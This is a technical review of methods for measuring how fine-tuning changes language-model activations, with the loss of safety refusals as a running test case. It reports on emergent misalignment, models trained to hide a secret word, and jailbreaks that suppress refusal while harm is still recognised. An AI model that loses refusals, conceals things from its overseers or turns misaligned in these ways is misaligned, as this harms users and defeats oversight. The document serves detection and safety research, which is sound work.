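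*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) uses harmless prompts as a control in the way the combined edits suggest. It compares three raw language models with their chat versions, so it measures the addition of refusal rather than its removal. For each pair, Nakamura collected displacements on 200 harmful prompts and found the direction that accounted for most of them. The cosine similarity between this direction and the chat model's refusal direction was only 0.18 to 0.39, because most of the displacement was common to harmful and harmless prompts. Subtracting the mean shift on 200 harmless prompts, a method called difference-in-differences, raised the similarity to 0.50 for Qwen, 0.77 for Llama and 0.86 for Gemma.

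Part of this agreement follows from how the two vectors are defined. The refusal direction is the chat model's mean activation on harmful prompts minus its mean on harmless ones. The average difference-in-differences is that vector minus the same difference in the raw model, so the two would be similar even if chat training had mostly just strengthened an existing distinction. The improvement over the uncorrected displacement is still useful evidence that a common shift can hide a specific one.

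Nakamura also found a simpler source of error in the prompt format. Chat models normally receive prompts inside a template that marks each speaker, and raw models don't. Giving both models the same template cut the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the displacement by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9.

A score for each input can help when nobody knows which prompts to separate. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) proposes a version of CKA that compares one input's similarities to all the other inputs before and after the change. For edit C, such a comparison gives about 0.996 for a typical harmful prompt and 0.99996 for a typical harmless one. The difference is small, but sorting the prompts by score would group the harmful ones together. The method still cannot detect edits A and B.

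### Benchmarks that compare several measures

The broadest comparison is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), which runs 24 similarity measures through six tests on language, image and graph networks. Two tests check whether the scores track differences in accuracy or in individual predictions between models trained with different seeds. Three check whether the scores separate models trained on different data, for example with correct and random labels. The last checks whether neighbouring layers score as more alike than distant ones.

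Linear CKA ranked first overall on language models, eighth on image models and eleventh on graph networks. Even within language, it did not win every test. These are the results for BERT models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews:

| Measure | Correlation with differences in predictions | Separating models by share of random labels | Separating models by reliance on a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
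| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Procrustes, scaled to equal size | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Procrustes, not scaled | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Cosine similarity after rotation | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

In the last two columns, 1 means perfect separation. The random-label test is the closest to training on contaminated data, and CKA was far from the best measure on that test. The two Procrustes rows differ only in whether the researchers rescaled the activations first, but the score was 0.86 without rescaling and 0.49 with it. Rescaling removes the overall size of the activations, which evidently accounted for much of the difference between these models. None of these five measures correlated significantly with differences in accuracy.

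In other comparisons, the ranking of the measures also depends on the test. Ding and colleagues found Procrustes distance more sensitive than CKA to the loss of useful information. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested which measure could match the layers of image networks trained from different starting weights. On one architecture, CKA matched layers correctly 96% of the time and Procrustes distance 19%. Their formula for Procrustes distance doesn't scale the activations, which may explain part of the gap. On a small vision transformer, CKA was correct only 35% of the time. They also tested stitching with a connecting layer trained to preserve accuracy. When they used it to compare the layers of a single transformer, it identified a layer as most similar to itself only 24% of the time.

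*From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) extends CKA and reports record results on some of the *ReSi* tests. The method turns the table of similarities among inputs into the probabilities of a random walk from input to input. Taking several steps reveals coarser structure, and multiplying the tables from different layers combines those layers in one comparison. But the method centres the similarity table first, so edit A would still leave the score at 1.

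None of the 24 measures in the benchmark is a Wasserstein distance or MMD. The tests use only the last hidden layer, except when comparing layers within a model. None of them compares a fine-tuned model with its base, and none covers refusal, emergent misalignment or backdoors.

The most direct comparison of transport distances and MMD comes from a different problem. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) uses distances between sets of activations to decide which parts of a model's reasoning deserve credit during training. Wasserstein distance gave the highest peak accuracy, but MMD and a simple nearest-point distance were close behind, and all three beat the standard training method. The cosine distance between means did worse than these three, and the comparison did not include CKA. If Wasserstein distance and MMD also perform similarly for fine-tuning, choosing between W₂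 and MMD may matter less than choosing the prompts, though nobody seems to have checked.

No published study appears to compare CKA, a transport distance and MMD on language models that lost refusal, became broadly misaligned or acquired a backdoor. The closest work is by Nghiem and colleagues, who test a detector for emergent misalignment against seven alternatives. These include the length of the mean shift, the size of the weight update and projections onto the main directions of change, but not CKA, W₂ or MMD.

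## Which layers does fine-tuning change most?

Measuring how far fine-tuning moved the activations at each layer gives a depth profile, a curve that usually rises towards the output. A layer's activations depend on every layer below it, so they can change a lot even if its own weights barely changed. A large change at one layer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned its new behaviour there.

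### Billa's 240 runs

Billa produced the broadest set of profiles, from 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Thirteen were transformers. The other two, Mamba and RWKV, process text by updating a running state instead of using attention. All the runs trained on Wikipedia sentences. Some models continued to predict the next word or hidden words, while others trained on what Billa calls contrastive objectives (SimCSE and Barlow Twins), which teach a model to represent two versions of the same sentence similarly.

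Billa compared the activations before and after training at each of seven depths, using Procrustes distance and 1 − CKA, then fitted a straight line through each measure's seven values. With standard training, the slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs on the nine smaller models and in all 12 runs on the larger ones.

A profile can have a positive slope even if the change doesn't rise steadily with depth. Billa describes the 189 profiles as monotonic or nearly so, but the full results include some that are neither. When Pythia-160m was trained on SimCSE, the Procrustes distance was 0.13 at the lowest depth, 1.18 at 40% of the way up and 0.57 at the output. The fitted line still slopes upwards because the first value is so low.

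On average, the final layer accounted for about 42% of the total change in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2, measured as the sum of 1 − CKA over the seven sampled depths. These shares depend heavily on the measure. For GPT-2 trained on next-word prediction, the final layer's share is 98% by CKA but only 62% by Procrustes distance. The gap may arise because CKA gives more weight to directions with higher variance. If the first token of each text has an enormous activation, averaging over tokens divides that activation by the length of the text. The averaged activations would then differ mainly because of text length, and CKA would barely reflect other differences until a layer where the outlier disappears.

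The objective affected the steepness of the profile. Billa compared the gradients each objective produces before any training. In eight of nine models, objectives further from the original tended to give steeper profiles.

### Other profiles

Earlier CKA studies of smaller models found a similar pattern. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, fine-tuned three relatives of BERT on twelve language tasks. In two of them, RoBERTa and ALBERT, the early layers stayed close to the base model, while the later ones no longer resembled any of its layers. Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, found that fine-tuning affected fewer layers in GPT-2 than in BERT but changed the last ones more. In T5, similarity to the base model rose again at the last encoder layer on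 some datasets.

Larger models can show the same late change. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, CKA between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-32B stayed above 0.98 for most of the model's depth and fell to about 0.94 at the end. The mean shift was below 1 in most layers and above 12 at the end.

Change across layers was less regular in the medical models that Tanwar and colleagues studied. It stayed low in Llama until a sharp rise in the final layers, but it oscillated in Qwen. In Phi it spiked early, fell, climbed again and dropped at the end. Tanwar and colleagues used a different measure, based on which neurons in each layer switch on or off, regardless of how strongly they fire. Their edit distance also lets the on/off pattern slide along the list of neurons, which can hide differences at fixed positions. The models had different training histories too, so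 it isn't clear whether the irregularity comes from the measure or from the fine-tuning.

### Giving every layer the same step size

Later layers are closer to the loss and often receive larger updates, which could produce a rising profile by itself. Billa tested this with a control called equal-step, which rescales each layer's update after every training step to exactly 0.1% of the size of that layer's weights, without changing the update's direction. If larger updates were the whole explanation, the rising profile should disappear under this control.

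The slope dropped sharply in some models but not in others. This table gives the Procrustes slopes for two objectives. "Word prediction" means predicting masked words for BERT and the next word for the other models.

| Model | Block type | Word prediction, standard | Word prediction, equal-step | SimCSE, standard | SimCSE, equal-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | sequential | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
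| OPT-125m | sequential | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| GPT-2 | sequential | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.11 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

In a sequential block, the feed-forward network processes the result of attention, while in a parallel block both read the same input. Billa suggests that sequential blocks make layers specialise by depth, so the slope persists when the updates are equal, whereas in parallel blocks it persists only if the objective itself treats depths differently. But this contrast didn't hold in larger models. With equal updates, the slope for next-word prediction fell to 0.10 in the sequential OPT-1.3B and rose to 0.27 in the parallel Pythia-1.4B.

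SimCSE uses a contrastive objective, and in models that read from left to right, such objectives send almost no gradient to the early layers. The control enlarges these small updates to full size, so the early layers receive mostly noise. In the GPT-2 run, the Procrustes distance was about 1 or more at every depth, out of a maximum of 1.41. The profile is flat because the training disrupted the whole model, so we can learn little from it about where SimCSE normally causes change.

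The equal-step control also changed the total amount of movement. Billa chose the step size to roughly match standard training, but in the word-prediction runs the Procrustes distances, added over the seven depths, were about two to five times as large as in standard training. The biggest increase was in Pythia-160m, one of the models whose slope disappeared. So the control shows that update size contributes to the profile but doesn't cleanly measure how much.

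### Change that a layer inherits

Even a perfect version of this control would leave another problem. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives, so any change lower down carries over to the layers above. Let x be a layer's input in the base model and x′ its input in the fine-tuned one, and let f and f′ be what the two versions of the layer add. The displacement after the layer is

(x′ − x) + [f′(x) − f(x)] + [f′(x′) − f′(x)]

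The first term is the displacement carried over from earlier layers. The second is the layer's own change, measured on the input it received before fine-tuning. The third is the layer's response to the changed input, which can be large even if its weights did not change.

Suppose a model has three layers, each of which adds half of its input to a running total that starts at 2 for a given prompt. Fine-tuning changes only layer 1, which now adds 1 more than before.

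| | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Fine-tuned model | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Displacement | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Displacement added by the layer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Layer's own change, on base input | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The displacement is largest after layer 3, even though fine-tuning did not change that layer. Dividing the displacement by the size of the base activation gives 33% after every layer, which still makes two unchanged layers look changed.

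In one condition, Billa froze the bottom half of the layers. BERT-base still had a Procrustes distance of 0.058 a tenth of the way up and 0.082 a quarter of the way up, compared with 0.066 and 0.098 when those layers were trainable. The frozen layers' weights couldn't change, so the change must have come from below them, presumably from the word embeddings.

Inheritance also makes the slopes that remained under equal-step weak evidence that fine-tuning changed later layers more. If every layer adds an independent displacement of the same length, the total after k layers grows as √k, so the profile rises even though every layer changed equally. Activations also grow with depth, which counteracts this rise when the measure divides by activation size.

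### Isolating a layer's own change

The simplest remedy is to subtract the displacement before a layer from the displacement after it. This removes the displacement that the layer merely passes on and needs no extra runs. The subtraction has to use the displacement vectors, because the difference between two distances or two CKA scores doesn't measure what the layer added. But as the toy example shows, a layer that fine-tuning didn't change can still add displacement because its input has changed.

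Feeding base activations into a single fine-tuned layer removes that response as well. A researcher saves the base model's input to each layer, passes it through the fine-tuned version of that layer, and subtracts the base version's output. Doing this for every layer takes about as much compute as one more run of the model. In the example, this method correctly identifies layer 1 as the only layer that changed. But the fine-tuned layer receives inputs it wouldn't normally get, so the method misses changes that take effect only in combination with changes in earlier layers.

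The effect of fine-tuned upper layers can depend on whether the lower layers are also fine-tuned. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, split models at one depth and ran all four combinations of base and fine-tuned lower and upper parts. For each combination, Zhou measured how much higher the logit (the raw score from which a model computes a probability) was for the fine-tuned model's next token than for the base model's. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the fine-tuned upper layers raised this difference by 3.43 on base activations and by 3.28 on activations from the fine-tuned lower layers. Across five instruction-tuned models, they raised it by 0.76 on base activations and by 2.44 on fine-tuned ones, so testing the upper layers only on base activations would have missed about two-thirds of their effect.

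Zhou then trained pairs of models to give identical answers in four formats. In each pair, one model received the format as an ordinary instruction and the other as an invented code word. In all six pairs, the code-word model's upper layers depended more on its own lower layers than the instruction model's did, so the same outputs can come from computation that is split differently between layers. Zhou also fitted a rotation between the base and fine-tuned activations before combining them. This made almost no difference to the instruction-tuned results, which supports the assumption that the two models share the same axes.

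### The most changed layer and the cause of a behaviour

A change in a layer may still have no effect on the behaviour of interest. When Phang and colleagues removed the top four layers of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to classify reviews, accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 95.5%, although the later layers differed most from the base model. The later layers had mostly passed on a result that lower layers had already computed. But removing even one or two layers from ELECTRA, the third model in the study, greatly reduced its performance.

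In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared the layers that changed most with the layers that mattered most for the task, across four models and six datasets. They estimated how much each connection in the fine-tuned model contributed to its task performance, then checked the estimates by disrupting the top-ranked connections. The important connections clustered in a few layers, which were largely different from the layers that had changed most. Some mismatch is expected, because a fine-tuned model can rely on a component that the base model already had.

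A layer-by-layer profile can be very repeatable without identifying a cause. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) found the largest CKA change at the third-to-last layer, and the profiles correlated at 0.99 across paraphrased prompts and across training seeds. But it describes this evidence as correlational and the layer as only a candidate.

To test whether particular layers cause a behaviour, a researcher can swap layers between the base and fine-tuned models and check whether the behaviour moves with them. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* tried this on OLMo2-13B, but one set of swaps changed accuracy on a general knowledge test by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, too little to rank the layers. Restricting training to certain layers had clearer effects. OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% on school mathematics problems when adapters were trained in only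 one inner fifth of the layers, compared with 28% when they were trained in all of them. This shows where training works well, but ordinary fine-tuning may produce the new behaviour in other layers.

Other swaps have also traced behaviour to layers well below the top. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that a change in how models answer questions about a text came from the first 8 layers of Apertus and the first 16 of OLMo 2. In Apertus, restoring the base model's attention blocks in those layers improved the score by 0.17, restoring the feed-forward blocks by 0.18, and restoring both by 0.59. Swapping one component at a time can therefore understate the combined effect of several. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) swapped attention patterns instead of weights and found that the middle layers accounted for most of the difference in how misleading cues affected answers. As a control, it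 swapped random sets of layers from outside the suspected region, which had little effect.

Some behaviours depend on many layers. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) used layer swapping and layer retraining to find where models memorise wrongly labelled examples. The two methods gave largely similar results, and both showed that the memorisation was spread throughout the model.

A behaviour can also depend on particular tokens. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) gave the base model a fine-tuned model's cache, which stores information from earlier tokens for use at later ones. This could transfer emergent misalignment to the base model, and copying in the other direction could partly or fully remove a fine-tuned behaviour. Tokens from the system prompt and chat template had a disproportionate influence, so a profile measured only at the last token could miss the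 positions where the behaviour originates.

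## Do the scores follow the loss of refusal?

Loss of refusal is the easiest harm to check a score against, because researchers can send a model harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and count the refusals. Hossain and colleagues did this with three guard models (models that screen requests): Granite Guardian, Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, and WildGuard, an open model built on Mistral-7B. They trained a low-rank adapter for each on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers.

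### Three guard models

They compared CKA with other measures at the deepest layer they examined. They measured displacement only within 32 directions, which they chose from the base model's activations on the probe set. Class distance is the gap between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and class separation (a Fisher score) divides that gap by the spread within the two groups. They also trained a second version of each model with a penalty on movement in the 32 directions.

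| Model | Version | Refusals out of 20 | CKA with base | Displacement | Class separation | Class distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | base | 17 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.68 | 12.19 |
| | fine-tuned | 0 | 0.00 | 48.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | with penalty | 15 | 0.98 | 30.44 | 0.55 | 11.36 |
| LlamaGuard | base | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.62 | 12.34 |
| | fine-tuned | 3 | 0.83 | 45.99 | 0.47 | 9.97 |
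| | with penalty | 5 | 0.83 | 38.00 | 0.54 | 11.25 |
| WildGuard | base | 7 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 | 11.03 |
| | fine-tuned | 1 | 0.83 | 17.21 | 1.01 | 7.94 |
| | with penalty | 4 | 0.86 | 17.17 | 1.08 | 8.64 |

Hossain and colleagues argue that the geometric measures (CKA and the two class measures) predict refusal better than displacement does. With the penalty, Granite's displacement fell by only 37%, yet CKA recovered to 0.98 and refusal to 75%. WildGuard had the smallest displacement of the three models but lost six of its seven refusals.

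The Granite result makes sense if most of the remaining displacement was a shift common to all prompts, which CKA ignores and which need not affect refusal. But the penalty used the same 80 prompts as the CKA scores, so the training directly protected what CKA measured. The WildGuard result compares raw displacements between models whose activations may differ greatly in length. The cosine similarity between WildGuard's activations before and after fine-tuning was only 0.30, so they changed a lot relative to their size.

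CKA tracks refusals no better on the same data. LlamaGuard and WildGuard both scored 0.83, although refusals rose from one to three in LlamaGuard and fell from seven to one in WildGuard. Across the six fine-tuned versions, the change in refusals has a rank correlation of 0.33 with CKA and close to zero with displacement. Without the unpenalised Granite model, the CKA correlation falls to −0.22. Six models are too few to rank the measures, but these results don't support the claim that geometry predicts refusal.

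WildGuard's class separation even rose slightly as its refusals disappeared. The gap between the two groups and the spread within them both shrank by about 30%, so their ratio hardly changed. Hossain and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning damaged the decision process above these directions. But they measured at the deepest layer, and the adapter did not alter the output layer that follows, so there was little above the measured layer for fine-tuning to damage.

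The refusal count is also crude. Each of the 20 prompts accounts for five percentage points, so LlamaGuard's rise could easily be chance. Hossain and colleagues identified refusals by keywords, which works poorly for guard models because they are built to classify requests. Even before fine-tuning, 90% of LlamaGuard's answers and 65% of WildGuard's counted as neither refusal nor compliance.

A larger test of WildGuard used four benchmarks, with another model as judge. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, so WildGuard did become less safe. With the penalty, the rate was 3.6%, well below the original 9.2%, although CKA with the original model was only 0.86. Similarity to the original model therefore can't show whether a change made the model safer or more dangerous.

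### Granite's exact zeros

After fine-tuning, Granite's CKA, class separation, class distance and cosine similarity with the base activations were all 0.00. Scrambled activations would be unlikely to give this result, because Hossain and colleagues computed CKA on 64 prompts without correcting its upward bias. The re-pairing formula given earlier predicts an average CKA of about 0.32 for two unrelated sets of activations with a participation ratio of 20. Even the lowest possible average, for activations that vary along a single direction, is 1/63, or 0.016.

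Activations that were identical across all prompts would better explain the zeros, and the zero cosine similarity suggests the activations were all zero. CKA is then undefined (0/0), but software often returns 0. A numerical failure, perhaps related to the 4-bit weights used in training, would explain all four zeros and the incoherent answers.

Hossain and colleagues offer a different explanation. Their specialisation hypothesis is that guard models concentrate safety in a few directions, which makes them efficient but brittle. Their evidence is that 77% of Granite's displacement lay within the 32 chosen directions. But if the new activations were zero, the displacement was the base activation with its sign reversed, and the 77% reflects the base model rather than the effect of fine-tuning. Either way, displacement also detected the collapse, so Granite doesn't help us choose between the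 measures.

### How many directions control refusal

A better reason to doubt that a whole-layer score would follow refusal is that refusal can depend on very few directions. According to *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a single refusal direction from a chat model's activations suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and that adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could control refusal.

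These findings are compatible. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in two chat models. One direction was enough to switch safety refusals on or off, and adding more helped little. But three extraction methods found different directions that worked about equally well. When a model was instructed to refuse every request, even five directions could not reliably control its refusals.

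*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear requests or tasks beyond the model's abilities. Adding any of these directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

These experiments show what an intervention can do to a model, but fine-tuning may remove refusal by another route.

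Recognising a harmful request and refusing it also seem to be separate. *Minionese* describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found a direction for harmfulness at the end of the request and a direction for refusal at the end of the chat template, the fixed tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

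### The CKA ratio

Zhu and colleagues used their ratio of CKA distances on harmful and harmless prompts to find the layers where fine-tuning changed the treatment of harmful requests in particular:

r = (1 − CKA_harmful) / (1 − CKA_harmless)

A ratio above 1 means that the geometry changed more among the harmful prompts. These are some of the values for their two Qwen2.5 models, with layers numbered from 0:

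| Model | Layer | Distance, harmful | Distance, harmless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 2 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 2.17 |
| 3B | 6 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 2.21 |
| 3B | 14 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.87 |
| 3B | 23 | 0.181 | 0.080 | 2.27 |
| 3B | 35 (last) | 0.541 | 0.528 | 1.02 |
| 7B | 17 | 0.220 | 0.147 | 1.50 |
| 7B | 27 (last) | 0.326 | 0.424 | 0.77 |

The distance on harmful prompts is largest at the last layer in both models, as in many depth profiles. The ratio peaks earlier, at layers 20–26 of the 3B model and 15–19 of the 7B model. Zhu and colleagues call these the safety-decision layers.

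In the 3B model, the ratio is between 1.85 and 2.21 at all five layers from 2 to 6. Zhu and colleagues dismiss the high ratios in the early layers as noise, but ratios this consistent may well reflect a real difference between the two prompt sets. The change is tiny, though, with all the distances below 0.03.

Retraining the models with a penalty on movement along a safety direction, which separates refusing from complying, tested whether the peak layers matter. In the 7B model, penalising layers 15–19 cut the rate of harmful compliance from 25.3% to 11.3%, slightly below the base model's 13.3%. Extending the penalty to layer 23, which added three layers with ratios below 1, raised the rate to 19.3%. In the 3B model, penalising the peak layers lowered the rate only from 20.3% to 18.7%, and matching the base model's 10.0% required penalising a wider range, layers 19–32.

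This is some evidence that the ratio finds useful layers, but the results may be noisy. In the 3B model, changing only the strength of the penalty made the rate vary between 7.7% and 18.0%, with no clear trend. An eight-point difference between two sets of layers could therefore be due to chance. The study also has no control that penalises the same number of randomly chosen layers.

### Recognising harm without refusing

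Zhu and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a layer's activations. One probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with about 98% accuracy before and after fine-tuning in both models, so the activations still contained information about harm. Another was trained to predict, from the activations on a harmful prompt, whether the model would refuse or comply. After fine-tuning, it did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome.

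The signal for refusing or complying was weak to begin with, at least in the 3B model. The base model refused so often that always guessing "refuse" would be right 91.7% of the time. At layer 18, where the signal first appeared, the probe's accuracy was 92.3%, or about two more correct guesses in 300 prompts. Accuracy is a poor measure when one outcome is so much more common.

The fine-tuned models may also still decide whether to refuse, but later, while reasoning. The training examples contained long reasoning traces, and the fine-tuned models began to produce such traces in 46% (3B) and 60% (7B) of their responses to harmful requests. In the 3B model, 41.7% of the responses with a trace were harmful, compared with 1.9% of those without. If the model decides while reasoning, activations from before the reasoning may not show whether it will comply. The models raised safety or ethical concerns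 before complying in 67% of the harmful responses with traces, which also suggests that they still recognised the harm.

Zhu and colleagues also compared displacement along the safety direction with the change in harmfulness score for each prompt. Among the roughly 100 prompts in each model whose score changed, the rank correlation was 0.475 for the 3B model and 0.277 for the 7B model. They interpret this as more harm where activations moved further from refusal. But they define movement away from refusal as negative, so a positive correlation fits that interpretation only if they subtracted the new score from the old one. They don't specify which order they used.

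### A larger test with frozen probes

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. It covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, made using five harmless datasets and three random seeds. The rate of harmful compliance rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them. The other 54 serve as the controls that smaller studies lack.

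They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in each base model, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. This tests whether the original signal is still in place, because a retrained probe could find the same information in a new form. Their main measure, retention, is the separation between the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests in the fine-tuned model, divided by the same separation in the base model.

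| Median | Refusal kept | Refusal weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Retention at the end of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Retention at the end of the chat template | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Retention of an unrelated property (request length), end of template | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Displacement at the end of the request, relative to class distance | 0.31 | 0.54 |

At the end of the request, the probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, just before the answer begins, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side. Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between retention at this later position and the rise in compliance was −0.87. Within each base model's family, every version with weakened refusal had lower retention than every version that kept its refusal.

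The request-length probe, used as a control, shows that fine-tuning disturbs the end of the template in general. But length separated the two groups completely in only two of the eight models, while harmfulness did so in all eight. Retraining the harmfulness probe recovered part of the loss, with a median retention of 0.67 where refusal had weakened, so some of the information was still present in a different form.

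Displacement also tended to be larger where refusal had weakened, but it was not a reliable indicator of that weakening across models. At the end of the request, activations in the Ministral-8B versions with weakened refusal moved by only 0.13–0.17 times the class distance, although compliance had risen by 22 to 67 points. In the corresponding Gemma-3-12B versions, activations moved by 0.90–1.00 times the class distance, while compliance rose by 11 to 16 points.

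No single retention threshold will work for every model. Five Gemma versions retained only 0.42–0.50 although their compliance rose by at most eight points, while the Qwen3-32B versions with weakened refusal retained 0.57–0.76 and their compliance rose by 11 to 20 points. The probes were also less accurate on requests from new sources. On those requests, median retention in models with weakened refusal fell to 0.84 at the end of the request, still above the 0.46 at the end of the template.

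The change appeared early. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the end of the template was 0.50 after 25 training steps and 0.45 after all 200. By step 25, compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. The measure could give an early warning, although Cao and colleagues don't claim that the shift causes the loss of refusal.

These results also make a real collapse in Granite Guardian less likely. Many of Cao and colleagues' runs used similar amounts of Alpaca data and a learning rate ten times higher, yet none erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Granite is a guard model rather than a chat model. Cao and colleagues didn't compute CKA, a Wasserstein distance or MMD. Their measure works because it tests for a known distinction at a particular token.

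### Choosing layers by their weights

A distance can also compare weights, which requires no prompts. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses one to decide which parts of an adapter to remove. For each layer, it subtracts the raw model's weights from the chat model's and treats the result as the safe direction of change. It then projects the adapter's update onto the space this difference spans and measures the distance dᵢ between the update and its projection. It removes the adapter from the ten layers with the largest distances.

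On Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on Alpaca, pruning reduced the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse from 25.2% to 4.6%. With 100 harmful examples mixed into a dialogue-summary dataset, pruning reduced the share from 25.3% to 6.9%, close to the original model's 5.2%, and barely changed summary quality.

It is less clear that the distance deserves the credit. The authors convert dᵢ into a score they call E-DIEM:

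E-DIEMᵢ = (d_max − d_min) / IQR · (dᵢ − d̄)

Here d̄ is the mean distance and IQR is the interquartile range. Both are the same for every layer, as are the maximum and minimum, so E-DIEM ranks the layers as the raw distance does. The older DIEM formula also only shifts and rescales the distance, so it gives the same ranking. Ao and colleagues report slightly better results with E-DIEM, but if they removed the top ten layers under both formulas, they removed the same ten each time, and the improvement must have another cause.

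The difference between two trained weight matrices usually has full rank, and projecting an update onto the space spanned by a square, full-rank matrix leaves the update unchanged. The published formula would then give a distance of zero in every case, so the calculation presumably used an approximation that the formula doesn't show.

The choice of layers may not matter much either. With the dialogue data, removing 5, 10, 15 or 20 layers left between 6.9% and 8.6% of harmful requests unrefused. An earlier method, SafeLoRA, selects layers by cosine similarity and replaces their updates with the projections instead of deleting them. It chose mostly the first and last layers, while E-DIEM chose layers throughout the model. When Ao and colleagues applied SafeLoRA's replacement to the layers E-DIEM chose, 6.7% of harmful requests went unrefused, compared with 8.6% for SafeLoRA. They didn't try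 removing ten layers at random, which might have restored refusal just as well.

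## What does the average shift in activations reveal?

CKA and centred Procrustes distance ignore the mean shift in activations, which can be the most informative part of the change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., October 2025) reports that the mean shift on unrelated web text often reveals the topic of the fine-tuning data.

They studied 33 fine-tuned models built on seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as bad tips for baking cakes. Six showed emergent misalignment after training on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Six played a guessing game in which they had to hide a secret word. The last had developed a preference for cats, although it was trained only on sequences of numbers.

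### Decoding the shift and adding it back

Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its base on 10,000 web texts and recorded the middle-layer activations of the first five tokens. They averaged the displacements at each position separately, which gave five mean shifts per fine-tuned model. They then used two methods to turn each shift, δ, into a list of tokens.

The logit lens treats δ as if it were the model's final activation. A language model normally computes next-token probabilities by normalising its final activation, multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row per vocabulary token, and applying a softmax. The logit lens applies the same steps to δ, computing softmax(W · norm(δ)), so tokens whose rows point in a similar direction to δ rank highest.

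Patchscope uses the model's later layers instead. The prompt contains pairs of identical items ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") followed by a question mark. The researchers replace the middle-layer activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ and record which tokens the fine-tuned model predicts next. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to name whatever δ represents. The researchers try 30 scales, have another language model pick the one that gives the most coherent tokens, and keep only tokens that rank fairly high with three versions of the prompt.

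They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ to the activation at every token as the model generated text. They chose the largest multiple that left the text coherent. The fine-tuned model already contains the shift, so steering exaggerates what training did.

One example is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on risky financial advice. On web text unrelated to money, Patchscope's top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began, "Triple the risk to make returns? High-growth stocks help you earn big."

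Across the types of model, 20–80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training topic, according to a grader model that knew the topic. These percentages are for the best of the five positions, so they are higher than the average over all five would be. But the average activations of either model alone, scored in the same way, gave far fewer relevant tokens.

### Could an investigator use it?

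To test whether the results were useful, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. The agent could also send a few prompts to both models. Other agents could only use chat. A grader scored each answer from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, an answer had to identify the broad topic to get a 2 and include specific facts to score higher.

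| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With mean-shift results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With mean-shift results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

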